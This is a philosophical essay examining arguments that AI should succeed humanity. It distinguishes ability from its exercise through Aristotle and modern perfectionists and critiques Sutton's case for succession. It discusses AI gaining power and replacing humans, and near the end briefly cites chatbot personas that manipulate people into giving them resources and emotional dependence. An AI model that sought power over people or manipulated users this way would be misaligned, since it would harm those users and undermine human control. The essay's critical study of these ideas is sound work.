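# Ability and its exercise in arguments for AI successors

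## The arguments for AI successors and the step from ability to value

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Replacement could mean that people live on with little power or that they die out, and successionists differ over how much of this they would welcome. One of several arguments for the view is that AI will be far more intelligent than we are, so its existence will be worth more than ours. Perfectionism, the ethical theory that the good consists in excellences such as knowledge, achievement and virtue, seems to support this argument. But an excellence can be either an ability or its exercise, and the strength of the argument depends greatly on which of the two has the value.

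### Who holds the view

An early and often retold episode is a quarrel between Larry Page, co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", meaning that he gave human beings more weight merely because of their species. Musk retold the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine so long as AI survived. All of this is Musk's side, and he was using the quarrel to explain why he started OpenAI. CNN asked Google for comment, according to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold,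 Delouya and Maruf, 2026). Even at face value, Page's reported reply did not mention intelligence, and he denied that species matters without saying what does.

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox reported that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Some guests wanted to merge people with machines, while a researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The following month David A. Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in an essay for the Wall Street Journal, and the technology press picked up the name, for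 example in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people hold the view, and the number is hard to tell. Vox denied that it was a fringe view, yet at the symposium Faggella told a dissenting speaker that the speaker was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. David Shapiro, a writer on AI who used to hold the view himself, described its supporters as a growing but still small group (Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*).

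Musk's own remarks have changed over time. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post that opens Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to have said that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, that he had recast his old warning while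 still worrying about safety. Months earlier, the blogger thezvi had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk would be satisfied so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, so even on that reading intelligence alone would not be enough.

Musk's latest statement, in an interview of 1 December 2026, points the other way. He supported expanding both biological and digital intelligence, and described people as a safeguard in case digital systems proved less resilient than they look (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026)). Two Chinese accounts differ on how he responded to the idea that people are a bootloader. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he declined to reduce people to one; according to the summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he allowed that they may be one but still sided with the human team.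 A safeguard can be useful without being valuable for its own sake, so the interview does not settle how he would rank human lives beside those of machines.

People also confuse the forecast that AI will take over with the judgement that it should. When Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that it is hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans, he was predicting who will have control (Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026)). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described an employee of a large AI laboratory who was resigned to succession but was not a successionist, since he expected a benevolent AI to rule us all but said he did not prefer that outcome. Others in the industry refuse to accept succession. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, as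 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" covers only people who want to build new AIs from scratch and let them displace us. It therefore hides a larger group who want human beings to turn into something else, by enhancement or by uploading their minds to computers. Torres, a fierce critic of both groups, also separates those who want the new beings to replace humanity from those who hope for coexistence, and thinks coexistence implausible because the new beings would have no reason to keep us. Whether our successors are built from scratch or descend from us matters to anyone who cares about who survives, but it matters less to an argument from ability, because if more intelligence makes for more value, it does so in an enhanced human as much as in a machine.

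### Four grounds for welcoming successors

The arguments rest on different things, and intelligence plays a different part in each.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues from descent. He observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even when those descendants differ from them. He uses "descendant" in the sense of general Darwinian theory, to mean a later thing that an earlier thing causes to exist and that shares its tendencies, including its tendency to produce more of the same. Human culture passes on tendencies, as DNA does, and advanced AIs are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can. Hanson concludes that they are literally our descendants and that we should treat them with a parent's indulgence. The weak point is the step from what they are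 to how we should treat them. Evolved creatures indulge their descendants because selection made them that way, and one of Hanson's readers replied that he had given no reason to care about descendants in this wider sense. Ability enters the argument only indirectly. Hanson thinks descendants are more worth indulging if, among other things, they are likely to spread widely, and a clever lineage presumably would.

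The philosopher Derek Shiller argues from welfare in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He holds that we have a strong moral reason to give the future a much better world if we can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. We may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever psychological traits we choose, including traits that would make their lives go better than ours. He concludes that we should bring our own species to an end and leave the planet's resources to them. The argument requires that artificial creatures have lives that can go well or badly for them, but not that they be more intelligent than we are.

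A third ground is physical or cosmic tendency. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Vox quotes him describing it as a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and writing that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". On this view, the universe is heading towards greater intelligence, but that alone doesn't show that we should help it get there. Stars tend to burn out, for example, and that gives us no reason to speed up the process.

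The remaining ground is ability, which is the subject of this report. In practice, people mix the four grounds. Faggella's talk in New York, for example, combined the capacity for moral value with the bliss that AIs might feel. His argument and that of the AI researcher Richard Sutton need their own discussion.

### The argument from ability

Stated in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will exceed human beings in cognitive ability.
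2. Cognitive ability is what makes lives or beings valuable, and more of it makes them more valuable.
3. So AI will be more valuable than human beings.
4. So AI should succeed human beings.

Few successionists state the argument this baldly, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of them without checking what they have written. Vox, for instance, attributes to them the belief that AIs could become our *moral* superiors, and a being can be very clever without being good. In Shapiro's reconstruction of their case, the machines would be both morally purer and more capable, therefore superior, and therefore entitled to take over the cosmos. The bald version is still useful because AI is gaining on us most plainly in cognitive ability, and because a reader who finds the conclusion natural has probably assumed something like premise 2 without noticing.

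Premise 1 is a forecast. On 22 November 2026 Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, made with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was unverified when Common Dreams reported the claim. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and long-standing sceptic, answered Musk that there is still no car that drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026)). His objection is about the breadth of AI's ability today, and a successionist can reply that broader ability will come later. This section therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that the forecast is true.

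The step from 3 to 4 is much less safe. A more valuable being can exist beside a less valuable one. Replacement follows only if the two compete for room or resources, and if we ought to bring about the greatest total value whatever happens to those who lose. Many people deny the second condition. A mother who would refuse to exchange her children for cleverer and kinder ones is not misjudging anyone's merits. Shapiro calls the step from "superior" to "must take over" a "non sequitur from hell", and he is right about the argument as it stands, because it needs a further moral premise that successionists would have to defend.

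The main problem, though, is in premise 2, because "cognitive ability makes beings valuable" has two meanings. It can mean that value lies in *having* the ability, whether or not the being ever uses it, or that value lies in *using it well*, in the understanding reached and the work done. If A is a being's ability and E is the excellence it achieves, E can never be greater than A. By premise 1, A will be higher for AI than for humans. Premise 3 then follows if value depends on A, but not if it depends on E, since a being with a very high A may have an E of nearly zero.

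Suppose a machine could achieve 100 units of excellence and achieves 2, while a person could achieve 10 and achieves 5. The machine is ten times as valuable as the person if we measure value by ability, but the person is more valuable, 5 to 2, if we measure it by achievement.

### Why perfectionism seems to help

A successionist who wants support for premise 2 will look to perfectionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold that certain states, activities or relationships are good in themselves, not because anyone desires or enjoys them. This differs from Shiller's concern with welfare, at least if welfare means pleasure or satisfied desire. Some perfectionists, following Aristotle, explain these goods as the development of human nature, especially its capacity for rationality. Others simply list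 objective goods, such as knowledge, friendship and aesthetic experience. Still others think that great achievements in art and science have value apart from any effect on human lives.

An AI has no human nature to develop, so a successionist has to either extend the Aristotelian version to other kinds of being or adopt one of the other two. The last is the easiest to apply to AI, because a great theorem could then have value whoever or whatever produced it. It also most clearly places the value in the achievement.

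The theory seems to support the argument partly because perfectionists do rank lives, some of them steeply. In what the encyclopedia calls the "superman" version, which it associates with Nietzsche, what matters most is the perfection of "those who are capable of achieving the most", and everyone else counts for nothing. A more moderate version gives every life some weight but counts greater perfections for more, perhaps with a multiplier, so that a life with twice the perfection has more than twice the value. The encyclopedia also notes that a perfectionist who cares only about total perfection could in principle favour sacrificing people of little potential for people of great potential. If AIs take the place of the people with great potential, this reasoning comes close to the successionist conclusion.

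Yet in each case ability only indicates who is likely to produce the excellence, and the excellence itself is given the weight. If a multiplier is applied to the invented figures, for example by squaring them, the person's lead over the machine grows from 5 against 2 to 25 against 4. The machine's 98 unused units are not counted. The encyclopedia's discussion of wasted talent, which draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, suggests the same conclusion. A person of extraordinary potential who settles for modest achievements has not plausibly achieved perfection, because she was capable of so much more. Her ability raises the standard we judge her by but adds nothing to what she has achieved.

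Successionists could reply in two ways. The first is to say that the value lies in developing a capacity, since perfectionists often speak of development. A capacity can be fully developed but idle, like the knowledge of Aristotle's expert who is asleep, so if development alone were the good, a trained machine that did nothing might have it. The second is to accept that the value lies in use and argue that able beings generally use their abilities, so a far more able being will very probably achieve far more. This turns premise 2 into a claim about achievement and adds a premise about what AIs will do, which needs its own evidence.

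## Aristotle's sleeping expert: why perfectionists value exercise

Most perfectionists hold that the value lies in using an ability, and many of them take their reasons from Aristotle. The sleeping expert combines two of his examples. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a virtuous man is asleep, and in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), a man has learnt grammar but is not using it. In both works Aristotle separates what a person can do from what the person is doing, a distinction that premise 2 of the argument from ability blurs.

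### The sleeper, the athletes and the grammarian

Aristotle begins *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* by looking for the chief good, which we want only for its own sake. He reports that nearly everyone calls it happiness, by which they mean living and doing well. In chapter 5 he asks whether it might be virtue, which he thinks is a better candidate than honour because honour depends on the people who bestow it. He rejects virtue too, because a person could have it while asleep or inactive for a whole life, and while suffering terribly, and no one would call that person happy "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs".

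This case does not fully isolate the effect of inactivity, because the suffering would spoil a life anyway. In chapter 8 Aristotle returns to the sleeper without the suffering. He writes that it makes no small difference whether we place the chief good in possession or in use. A state of mind can be present and produce nothing good, as in a man who is asleep, but someone engaged in the activity must be acting, and acting well. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to those who compete and not to the most beautiful and the strongest, because the winners come from among the competitors. Competing is not enough either, since most competitors do not win.

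Aristotle gives the theory behind these examples in chapter 7. A good lyre-player is one who plays well, so he looks for something that human beings do as such. He settles on a life of reason, which he notes could mean either having reason or using it. He chooses using it, saying only that this seems the more proper sense of the term, and concludes that the human good is activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life. Because he argues so little for choosing use over possession, his conclusion depends heavily on the examples of the sleeper and the athletes. He does not say that idle virtue is worthless, and he remarks in the same chapter that we would choose reason and every virtue even if nothing came of them. He denies only that having them is the *chief* good.

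Aristotle also discusses ability that has not yet come into use. In chapter 9, he says that a boy cannot be happy because the boy is too young for the acts happiness requires. People who call a boy happy are congratulating him on their hopes for him.

In *De Anima*, Aristotle distinguishes kinds of ability. In the translation that Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, he says we call people knowers in three senses, which one might label aptitude, mastery and use.

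1. Any human being has the aptitude, as a member of a kind that can know things.
2. Someone who has learnt grammar has mastery, and can put the knowledge to use at will so long as nothing outside him prevents it.
3. Someone who is at this moment recognising a particular letter A is using the knowledge, and is a knower in the most proper sense.

Instruction changes a person with only aptitude into one with mastery. Beginning to use that mastery is not the same kind of change, just as a builder is not altered when he builds a house. The difference between aptitude and mastery is easy to miss in ordinary speech, because we can say of both a boy and a grown man that he could be a general, though we mean something much weaker about the boy.

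A successionist could draw some support from *De Anima II.1*, where Aristotle says that people speak of actuality in two ways, "first as knowledge is, and second as contemplating is". On this account, knowledge that someone has but is not using is already a kind of actuality. But Aristotle is explaining there what a soul is, and he does not rank anything as better or worse. In the *Ethics*, where he does discuss value, he places the good in use rather than possession.

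Aristotle reasons in the same way about the gods in Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Everyone takes them to be the most blessed of beings, and it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts or braving dangers. Yet nobody supposes that they sleep like Endymion, the youth of Greek myth who never wakes. They must be doing something, and Aristotle concludes that they contemplate. Since he thinks even a divine mind is blessed because of what it does, he would have to ask what an AI with godlike ability does before calling it blessed.

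### What modern perfectionists kept

Philosophers associate the modern version most with Thomas Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993). According to von Kriegstein's critical article *Perfection and Success* (*Ergo*, 2024), Hurka and later defenders such as George Sher and Gwen Bradford share the view that what is good for human beings is to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature.

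To derive particular goods from the formula, a perfectionist has to say which capacities are central and what exercising them involves. According to von Kriegstein, Hurka looks for what is essential to human beings and finds theoretical rationality, which he thinks we exercise excellently by having many true, justified beliefs that are connected in complex ways. Bradford looks for what is characteristic of human beings and finds practical rationality and the will. We exercise these by making good plans and working hard to carry them out, which she also takes to be the mark of a valuable achievement. She adds that the capacities perfectionists care about are capacities to engage in activities.

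Sher is stricter and places the value in exercise that achieves the capacity's goal. He argues that if the mere exercise of our capacities were good, virtually every life would be good, presumably because nearly everyone thinks and plans.

Perfectionists who work from a list of goods hold much the same view. In his encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) gives knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals as historical examples. These are things that a person attains or does, and they do not include intelligence.

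### Two people of equal talent

To see why use matters, compare two women, Anna and Clara, with the same gift for mathematics and the same training. Anna works at it for forty years, comes to understand a field deeply and proves some good theorems. Clara never opens a mathematics book after her last examination and leads a pleasant life that makes no use of her gift. To keep other considerations out, suppose that Anna's papers stay in a drawer and help nobody, and that the two women are equally happy. Hardly anyone believes that their lives are equally good in this respect, as they would be if the good were having the ability. Anna's life includes understanding and proofs that Clara could have achieved but didn't.

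Our regret that Clara's gift is wasted supports the view that an ability's value lies in its exercise. Someone might take the regret to show that the gift itself is valuable, since nobody regrets the waste of something worthless. But a gift is wasted when it goes unused, and if the value lay in having it, Clara would have lost nothing.

If two people of unequal talent do the same work with the same understanding, an obituary writer would not credit the more talented one with work she could have done but didn't. A perfectionist like Bradford, who counts intense effort as an exercise of the will, might even prefer the less talented person's life, because the same work took more effort.

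Still, these comparisons don't show that unused ability is worthless. Clara's gift might have a small value, far less than that of Anna's achievements. To find out, one has to look for states that seem good even when nobody is using them.

### Knowledge that its owner is not using

Knowledge is the hardest case for the claim that only the exercise of an ability counts. A mathematician who knows a theorem still knows it while she sleeps, so if knowledge is one of the goods, she seems to have that good even then.

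Hurka's account of knowledge appears to allow that a sleeping expert's knowledge is good. In *Value Theory*, he describes knowledge and achievement as two ways for a mind and the world to match. In knowledge the belief has to fit the world, and in achievement the person makes the world fit a goal. A belief that fits the world still fits it while the believer sleeps. Von Kriegstein reports that Hurka's 1993 book defines knowledge in terms of true and justified believing, a definition that also doesn't require the person to have the beliefs in mind. Hurka adds that it can be good if someone stumbles onto valuable knowledge or is born with a virtuous character, so on his view a good state need not even result from the person's own efforts.

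A perfectionist who follows Aristotle should therefore not say that only activities have value. This concession helps the successionist less than it may seem to, because knowing something is different from being able to find it out. The sleeping mathematician already knows her theorem, whereas Clara could have worked out the theorems that Anna proved but doesn't know them. Premise 2 is about cognitive ability, and when people call AI more intelligent than us, the ability they have in mind is largely a power to come to know and do things.

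Her knowledge might seem good while she sleeps because the match between belief and fact is valuable in itself. Or we might be thinking of the day she worked the theorem out, or of the use she will make of it in the morning. To separate these explanations, imagine that surgeons give a man in a coma a true and well-founded belief in the theorem, and that he dies without waking. (It is doubtful that surgery could make a belief well founded, but suppose it can.) He never learnt the theorem and will never think about it. A philosopher who values the match for its own sake has to say that the operation put something good into his life, and may be content with that. But it is hard to believe that it added very much, compared with what the mathematician had when she first understood the proof.

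### Character at rest

Hurka (2006) discusses the sleeper in connection with character. *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* asks whether the primary good is a standing trait, such as being a generous person, or an "occurrent" state, meaning an act, desire or feeling at a particular time. Hurka describes an extreme answer that comes from taking literally a formula common among followers of Aristotle, that the virtues are the traits a person needs to flourish. On that reading the traits have all the value, and brave and generous acts are only side effects. A successionist would need something like this to be true of intelligence. Aristotle, as Hurka reads him, thought that the active exercise of virtue contributes most to a good life, but he counted an act as virtuous only if it came from a firm and settled character.

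Hurka argues that an act doesn't even need a standing trait behind it to have value. If your companion gives a homeless woman $20 out of concern for her, you call the act generous without asking whether your companion does this often. You can even call it *uncharacteristically* generous without contradicting yourself. And if a soldier threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, no military committee would refuse him a medal because he might have been acting out of character. Hurka concludes that if two acts come from the same motive, felt with the same force, the one that springs from a stable trait is no better in itself than the one that does not.

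He does allow dispositions some worth. They are very useful, since a kind person will do many kind things, and moral education should aim at them for that reason. He also thinks his view can accept a 1939 claim by the philosopher W. D. Ross that a habitually unselfish person's state of mind is better in itself than a habitually selfish person's, even when neither is acting on it. But he expects a disposition's value in itself to be typically less than that of the acts and feelings it leads to.

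Um (2015), in *Virtue, Virtuous Activity, and Moral Self-Indulgence*, an unpublished conference paper and work in progress, argues that virtue has only potential intrinsic value until someone exercises it. On Um's view, virtue is a disposition to respond well to whatever situation arises, and even when exercised it has actual value only as part of the virtuous activity as a whole. Um imagines Harry, who would risk death to save a stranger but spends his life in a peaceful village where everyone is virtuous and nobody needs saving. Um also imagines Bella, who is fully benevolent but sleeps for her entire life, and holds that her benevolence has no actual value. If we feel that it must have some, Um suggests, this is because we usually learn of people's virtues by watching what they do, and so find it very hard to imagine a virtue that its owner never exercises.

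Um also wants to answer Hurka's objection that virtue ethics makes people care more about their own virtue than about those they help. If unexercised virtue has no value, nobody has reason to treasure it for its own sake. That is a good reason for a virtue ethicist to want the conclusion, but it is hardly evidence for it, and Ross's comparison is still somewhat persuasive. Of two people who will never wake, one kind and one cruel, many of us would think the kind one better. This may partly be a judgement about the person rather than the life. Harry is braver than his timid neighbour, but it is a separate question whether his courage made his life any better if he never exercised it. On that question Um and Hurka disagree less than they seem to, since Um gives an idle disposition no value and Hurka is willing to give it little. Um does not extend the claim to knowledge, which appears in the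 paper, along with pleasure, as something that can be good apart from any activity.

### Developing a capacity, and resting afterwards

The modern formula mentions developing capacities as well as exercising them. Kauppinen (2009), in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, points out that these are different but affect each other, because exercise both requires development and furthers it. "Development" can also mean either a process or its result. The process is itself an activity, since someone who is learning grammar is exercising the ability to learn. If a medical student dies the week before she would have begun work as a surgeon, her years of study were worth something, but she was exercising abilities throughout them. The result is the acquired skill, which the sleeping expert has. Because the formula joins development and exercise with "and", it leaves open what that skill would be worth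 alone. A perfectionist could give it some value, as Hurka lets Ross do for character, without ranking Clara equal to Anna.

If exercise is what counts, however, a person who stops working seems to give up something valuable. The philosopher Dan Haybron objected to this implication of perfectionism with the case of Angela, a distinguished British diplomat aged 62 who could retire to Tuscany and enjoy good company, food, walks and books. When a crisis breaks out, she instead takes an important post, works for six more years, and has five quiet years before a stroke kills her. Haybron thinks she would have been better off retiring at once, although the post made fuller use of her capacities.

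Kauppinen replies that this is a problem only for forms of perfectionism that ignore what came before the moment of choice. On his "diachronic" view, past exercise counts too, and what matters is a balanced pattern over a whole life. Angela has already had her career, but her capacities for friendship and family life have never been central, so retiring would complete the pattern. By contrast, he says, a second diplomat who has always taken it easy should accept the same offer. Kauppinen leaves open whether people may choose when to focus on each capacity or whether the natural stages of human life determine the timing.

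Kauppinen illustrates the idea with invented scores, from 0 to 100, for how far a person develops and exercises each of three capacities over a lifetime. He weights the capacities by 1.5, 1 and 0.8, according to how central they are to human nature. Angela scores 80, 50 and 20 if she stays in diplomacy, and 60, 50 and 37 if she retires early. The weighted totals are 186 for the career and 169.6 for early retirement. Kauppinen then subtracts a penalty for imbalance, the sum of the distances between the unweighted scores and their average. He gives this as 60 for the career and 25 for early retirement, though the latter distances add up to 24. After the penalty, early retirement scores higher, at about 145 to the career's 126.

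Kauppinen chose the figures to fit the case, so they prove nothing by themselves. In Tuscany, Angela would no longer use her skill in diplomacy, but her life would be no worse for it, because she had already used that skill for years. Aristotle defended rest on narrower grounds. He thought we need it because we cannot work continuously, and that we take it "for the sake of activity". For Kauppinen, Angela's retirement is itself activity, in which she uses abilities she neglected during her career.

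### Whether exercise is enough

The examples of sleeping mathematicians and idle heroes suggest that something other than exercise may have value. Von Kriegstein argues that exercise also falls short of explaining the goods that perfectionists most often cite. Someone who reasons carefully from misleading evidence exercises her rationality as fully as someone with sound evidence, but she ends up with a false belief. Similarly, an excellent plan carried out with great effort can fail through bad luck. A theory that values only the development and exercise of capacities therefore values good reasoning and determined work, but leaves out the success that knowledge and achievement also require.

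Defenders of perfectionism have tried to explain why success matters. Hurka suggested that human beings are essentially situated in the world, which would help to explain why dealing with it successfully matters. Von Kriegstein answers that being situated is not a capacity anyone can exercise, and that we are no less situated when we fail. Sher and Bradford hold that the capacities have goals of their own, such as truth in the case of theoretical reason, so exercising them successfully includes reaching those goals. Von Kriegstein considers this the most promising reply but doubts that it works, because a person can pursue a goal just as well and miss it. He imagines two equally outstanding applicants to the University of Southern California in successive years. The university admits one and rejects the other, only because it has set aside an unusual number of places for women rowers that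 year. Only the successful applicant has achieved something, yet von Kriegstein finds no difference in how far each exercised her abilities.

A perfectionist could accept the consequence and say that whatever is valuable in knowledge is also present in a well-reasoned false belief. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists ought to give this reply, although it conflicts with most people's belief that when the Wright brothers finally flew, their success added something to their persistence. He is attacking the argument that we should accept perfectionism's basic principle *because* it explains the familiar list of goods so neatly. He does not claim to have refuted perfectionism, since anyone convinced of the principle on other grounds can adjust the details until they fit.

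The outcome of this exchange matters little for the argument from ability, because a being must use its abilities to realise great value whether or not it must also succeed. The objection does make it more attractive to list knowledge and achievement as goods in their own right, without deriving them from capacities. On such a list, the sleeping mathematician may well have something of value, and Clara still lacks what Anna has.

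### A weaker claim

Most perfectionists could accept that unused ability has little or no value in itself without a history or prospect of use. This is weaker than the claim that only exercise has value, which is too strong for anyone who agrees with Ross about character or counts a sleeper's knowledge as a good. "Little" allows for Ross's view, and "no" allows for Um's. A history of use explains why retirement doesn't make Angela's life worse, and a prospect of use explains why people congratulate a promising boy. In both cases the value comes mainly from the activity, and a prospect is worth only as much as the chance that it will come about.

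Some perfectionists might still hold that the good consists in traits and that acts are their side effects. If they held the same about intelligence, they would have the premise that successionists need. They would also have to accept that, as far as mathematics goes, Clara's life was as good as Anna's.

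## Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella: two cases for welcoming successors

Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella both welcome successors to humanity and talk a great deal about intelligence, but neither rests his case on ability alone. Faggella comes much closer to doing so than Sutton does. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Faggella is the market researcher who held the "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York.

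### Sutton's four steps

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton for about an hour (*Richard Sutton*) and turned to succession at the end. Sutton said that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, and gave an argument in four steps.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
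2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

In this argument, nobody can halt research that some group wants to pursue, because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole. The research therefore continues past human-level intelligence, and its products end up in charge.

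Every step in Sutton's argument is a forecast, so the conclusion would follow even if the successors were cruel or felt nothing. Sutton seems to accept this, since he said that the future he was describing could turn out well or badly, and that he was trying to be realistic about where we are and then ask how we should feel about it. Patel agreed with all four steps and still worried about what the successors would be like, without contradicting himself.

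The forecast is also open to doubt. People have restrained some technologies, such as human cloning, without a world government, although the reward for breaking ranks was much smaller. And the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Sutton would presumably answer that the difference in intelligence between two people is tiny beside the difference between a person and a superintelligence. In the fourth step, though, Sutton also assumes that AI will use its ability, at least to acquire things, because an intelligent system gains resources only if it tries to get them. A perfectionist would find little to admire in that, since a brilliant financier who corners the copper market gains power without adding anything to knowledge or virtue.

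Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why people might move so easily from forecasting an AI takeover to welcoming it. People who build AI while knowing that it could be catastrophic feel a painful tension. Stories in which our replacement is destined or heroic relieve that tension, so they spread whether or not they are true. One reader objected that it is bad form to diagnose opponents before answering their arguments. That seems fair, and the comfort some people take in Sutton's forecast doesn't make it less likely to be right. If it is right, we have a reason to prepare for AI successors, but we would need another reason to welcome them.

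### Why Sutton thinks we should be glad

Sutton offered several such reasons, briefly and without claiming that they proved anything. His first was that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, so finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. A perfectionist can agree, because understanding the mind is a considerable excellence. But the understanding would be ours whether or not we then handed the world to the machines we had built, so it gives us no reason to hand it over, just as the achievement of understanding how a virus works gives nobody a reason to release it.

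Next Sutton asked his listeners to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He called plants, animals and people replicators, meaning that they can make more of themselves without understanding how they work, as parents produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers, by contrast, understand what they make, so they can change it in new ways and at new speeds. Once AIs design other AIs, he thinks, design could take over from replication entirely. He counts this as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the dust that formed stars, then planets, then life.

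The makers of AI probably don't understand it as well as this requires. Patel spoke of "entities we don't fully understand", and today's systems owe their abilities to training that nobody designs in detail. Sutton may have had later systems in mind, since he regards large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a dead end. Copying would not disappear either. Earlier in the interview, Sutton wondered whether an AI with more computing power should make itself smarter or send out copies of itself to learn things elsewhere.

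More importantly, the objection to effective accelerationism applies here too, since a new stage in the history of the universe could be momentous without being good. The best perfectionist case for Sutton's stage is probably that making something with understanding is itself an excellence that blind reproduction lacks. On that account, the value lies in designing with understanding, so an AI that could design minds but never did would not have it.

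Sutton then said that we can regard AIs as our offspring, be proud of them and "celebrate their achievements", or we can say that they are not us and be horrified. To him this feels like a choice, although he found it strange that people could hold so strongly to something they had chosen. This is more modest than Robin Hanson's claim that AIs are literally our descendants, but also weaker, because anyone free to adopt the proud attitude is free to refuse it. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough anyway, since Nazis were human and we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we learnt that they would be Nazis.

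*Why I am not a successionist* argues against the family comparison. Human beings evolved from earlier apes, but suppose instead that chimps had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas had become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and taken over the planet. Rearing the llamas would not have made the chimps their parents, so a chimp need not feel like a proud father. Because the llamas are good, the example leaves open whether their lives might be better than the chimps'.

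The word "achievements" matters more for the argument from ability. Parents who celebrate a daughter's achievements celebrate things she has done. When she is born, they have only hopes for her, like the people in Aristotle who congratulate a boy on the happiness he may one day have. If Sutton means the word seriously, he thinks the value of our successors lies in what they go on to do, so there is nothing to celebrate yet.

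Sutton also said that people's attitudes to AI depend greatly on how content they are with the world as it is. He called it "pretty bad" and said humanity "has not had a super good track record". Patel answered that a Russian who was sick of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting the Bolshevik Revolution. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first", and he thought it rather aggressive to insist that the future must evolve in one particular way.

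He also said it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with the four steps. If the most intelligent things gain power whatever anybody wants, consent makes no difference to the outcome, and Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future. Sutton could say that consent matters to how succession happens, for example through gradual, chosen enhancement, even if it cannot prevent succession. He would then have to oppose many of the ways AI could take over.

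### Judging people by their record and AI by its promise

Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He adds that something is intelligent if it *can* achieve goals. So when he predicts that AI will be far more intelligent than we are, he is predicting what it will be able to do. But he criticises humanity by pointing to what people have actually done.

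He does not compare the two in a single argument, but anyone who comes away from the interview thinking that AI looks better than humanity has probably made that comparison. In the invented example about premise 2, that would mean comparing the 5 units the person achieved with the 100 the machine could achieve, and leaving out the 2 it did achieve.

Humanity's actual record is well ahead of AI's, and Sutton more or less says so. After his complaint he added that humanity is maybe "the best thing that there has been". Its record includes the atom bombs he mentions, but also nearly all the science and art there is, and his own work on reinforcement learning. AI's record is short and growing quickly. Sutton, who plays chess, admires AlphaZero, a program that learnt the game without human examples and will give up pieces for a long-term advantage in position. Patel brought up the AI system that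 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kulveit describes a worse part of the record, chatbot personas that persuade people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. People built all of these systems, so much of the credit and blame is also ours.

Whether a more able species would have a better record than ours also depends on why ours is bad. Sutton complained that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. Extremely intelligent people made those bombs. If the worst parts of our history come from using ability badly, or from giving power to people who did, then a more able species could have a worse record.

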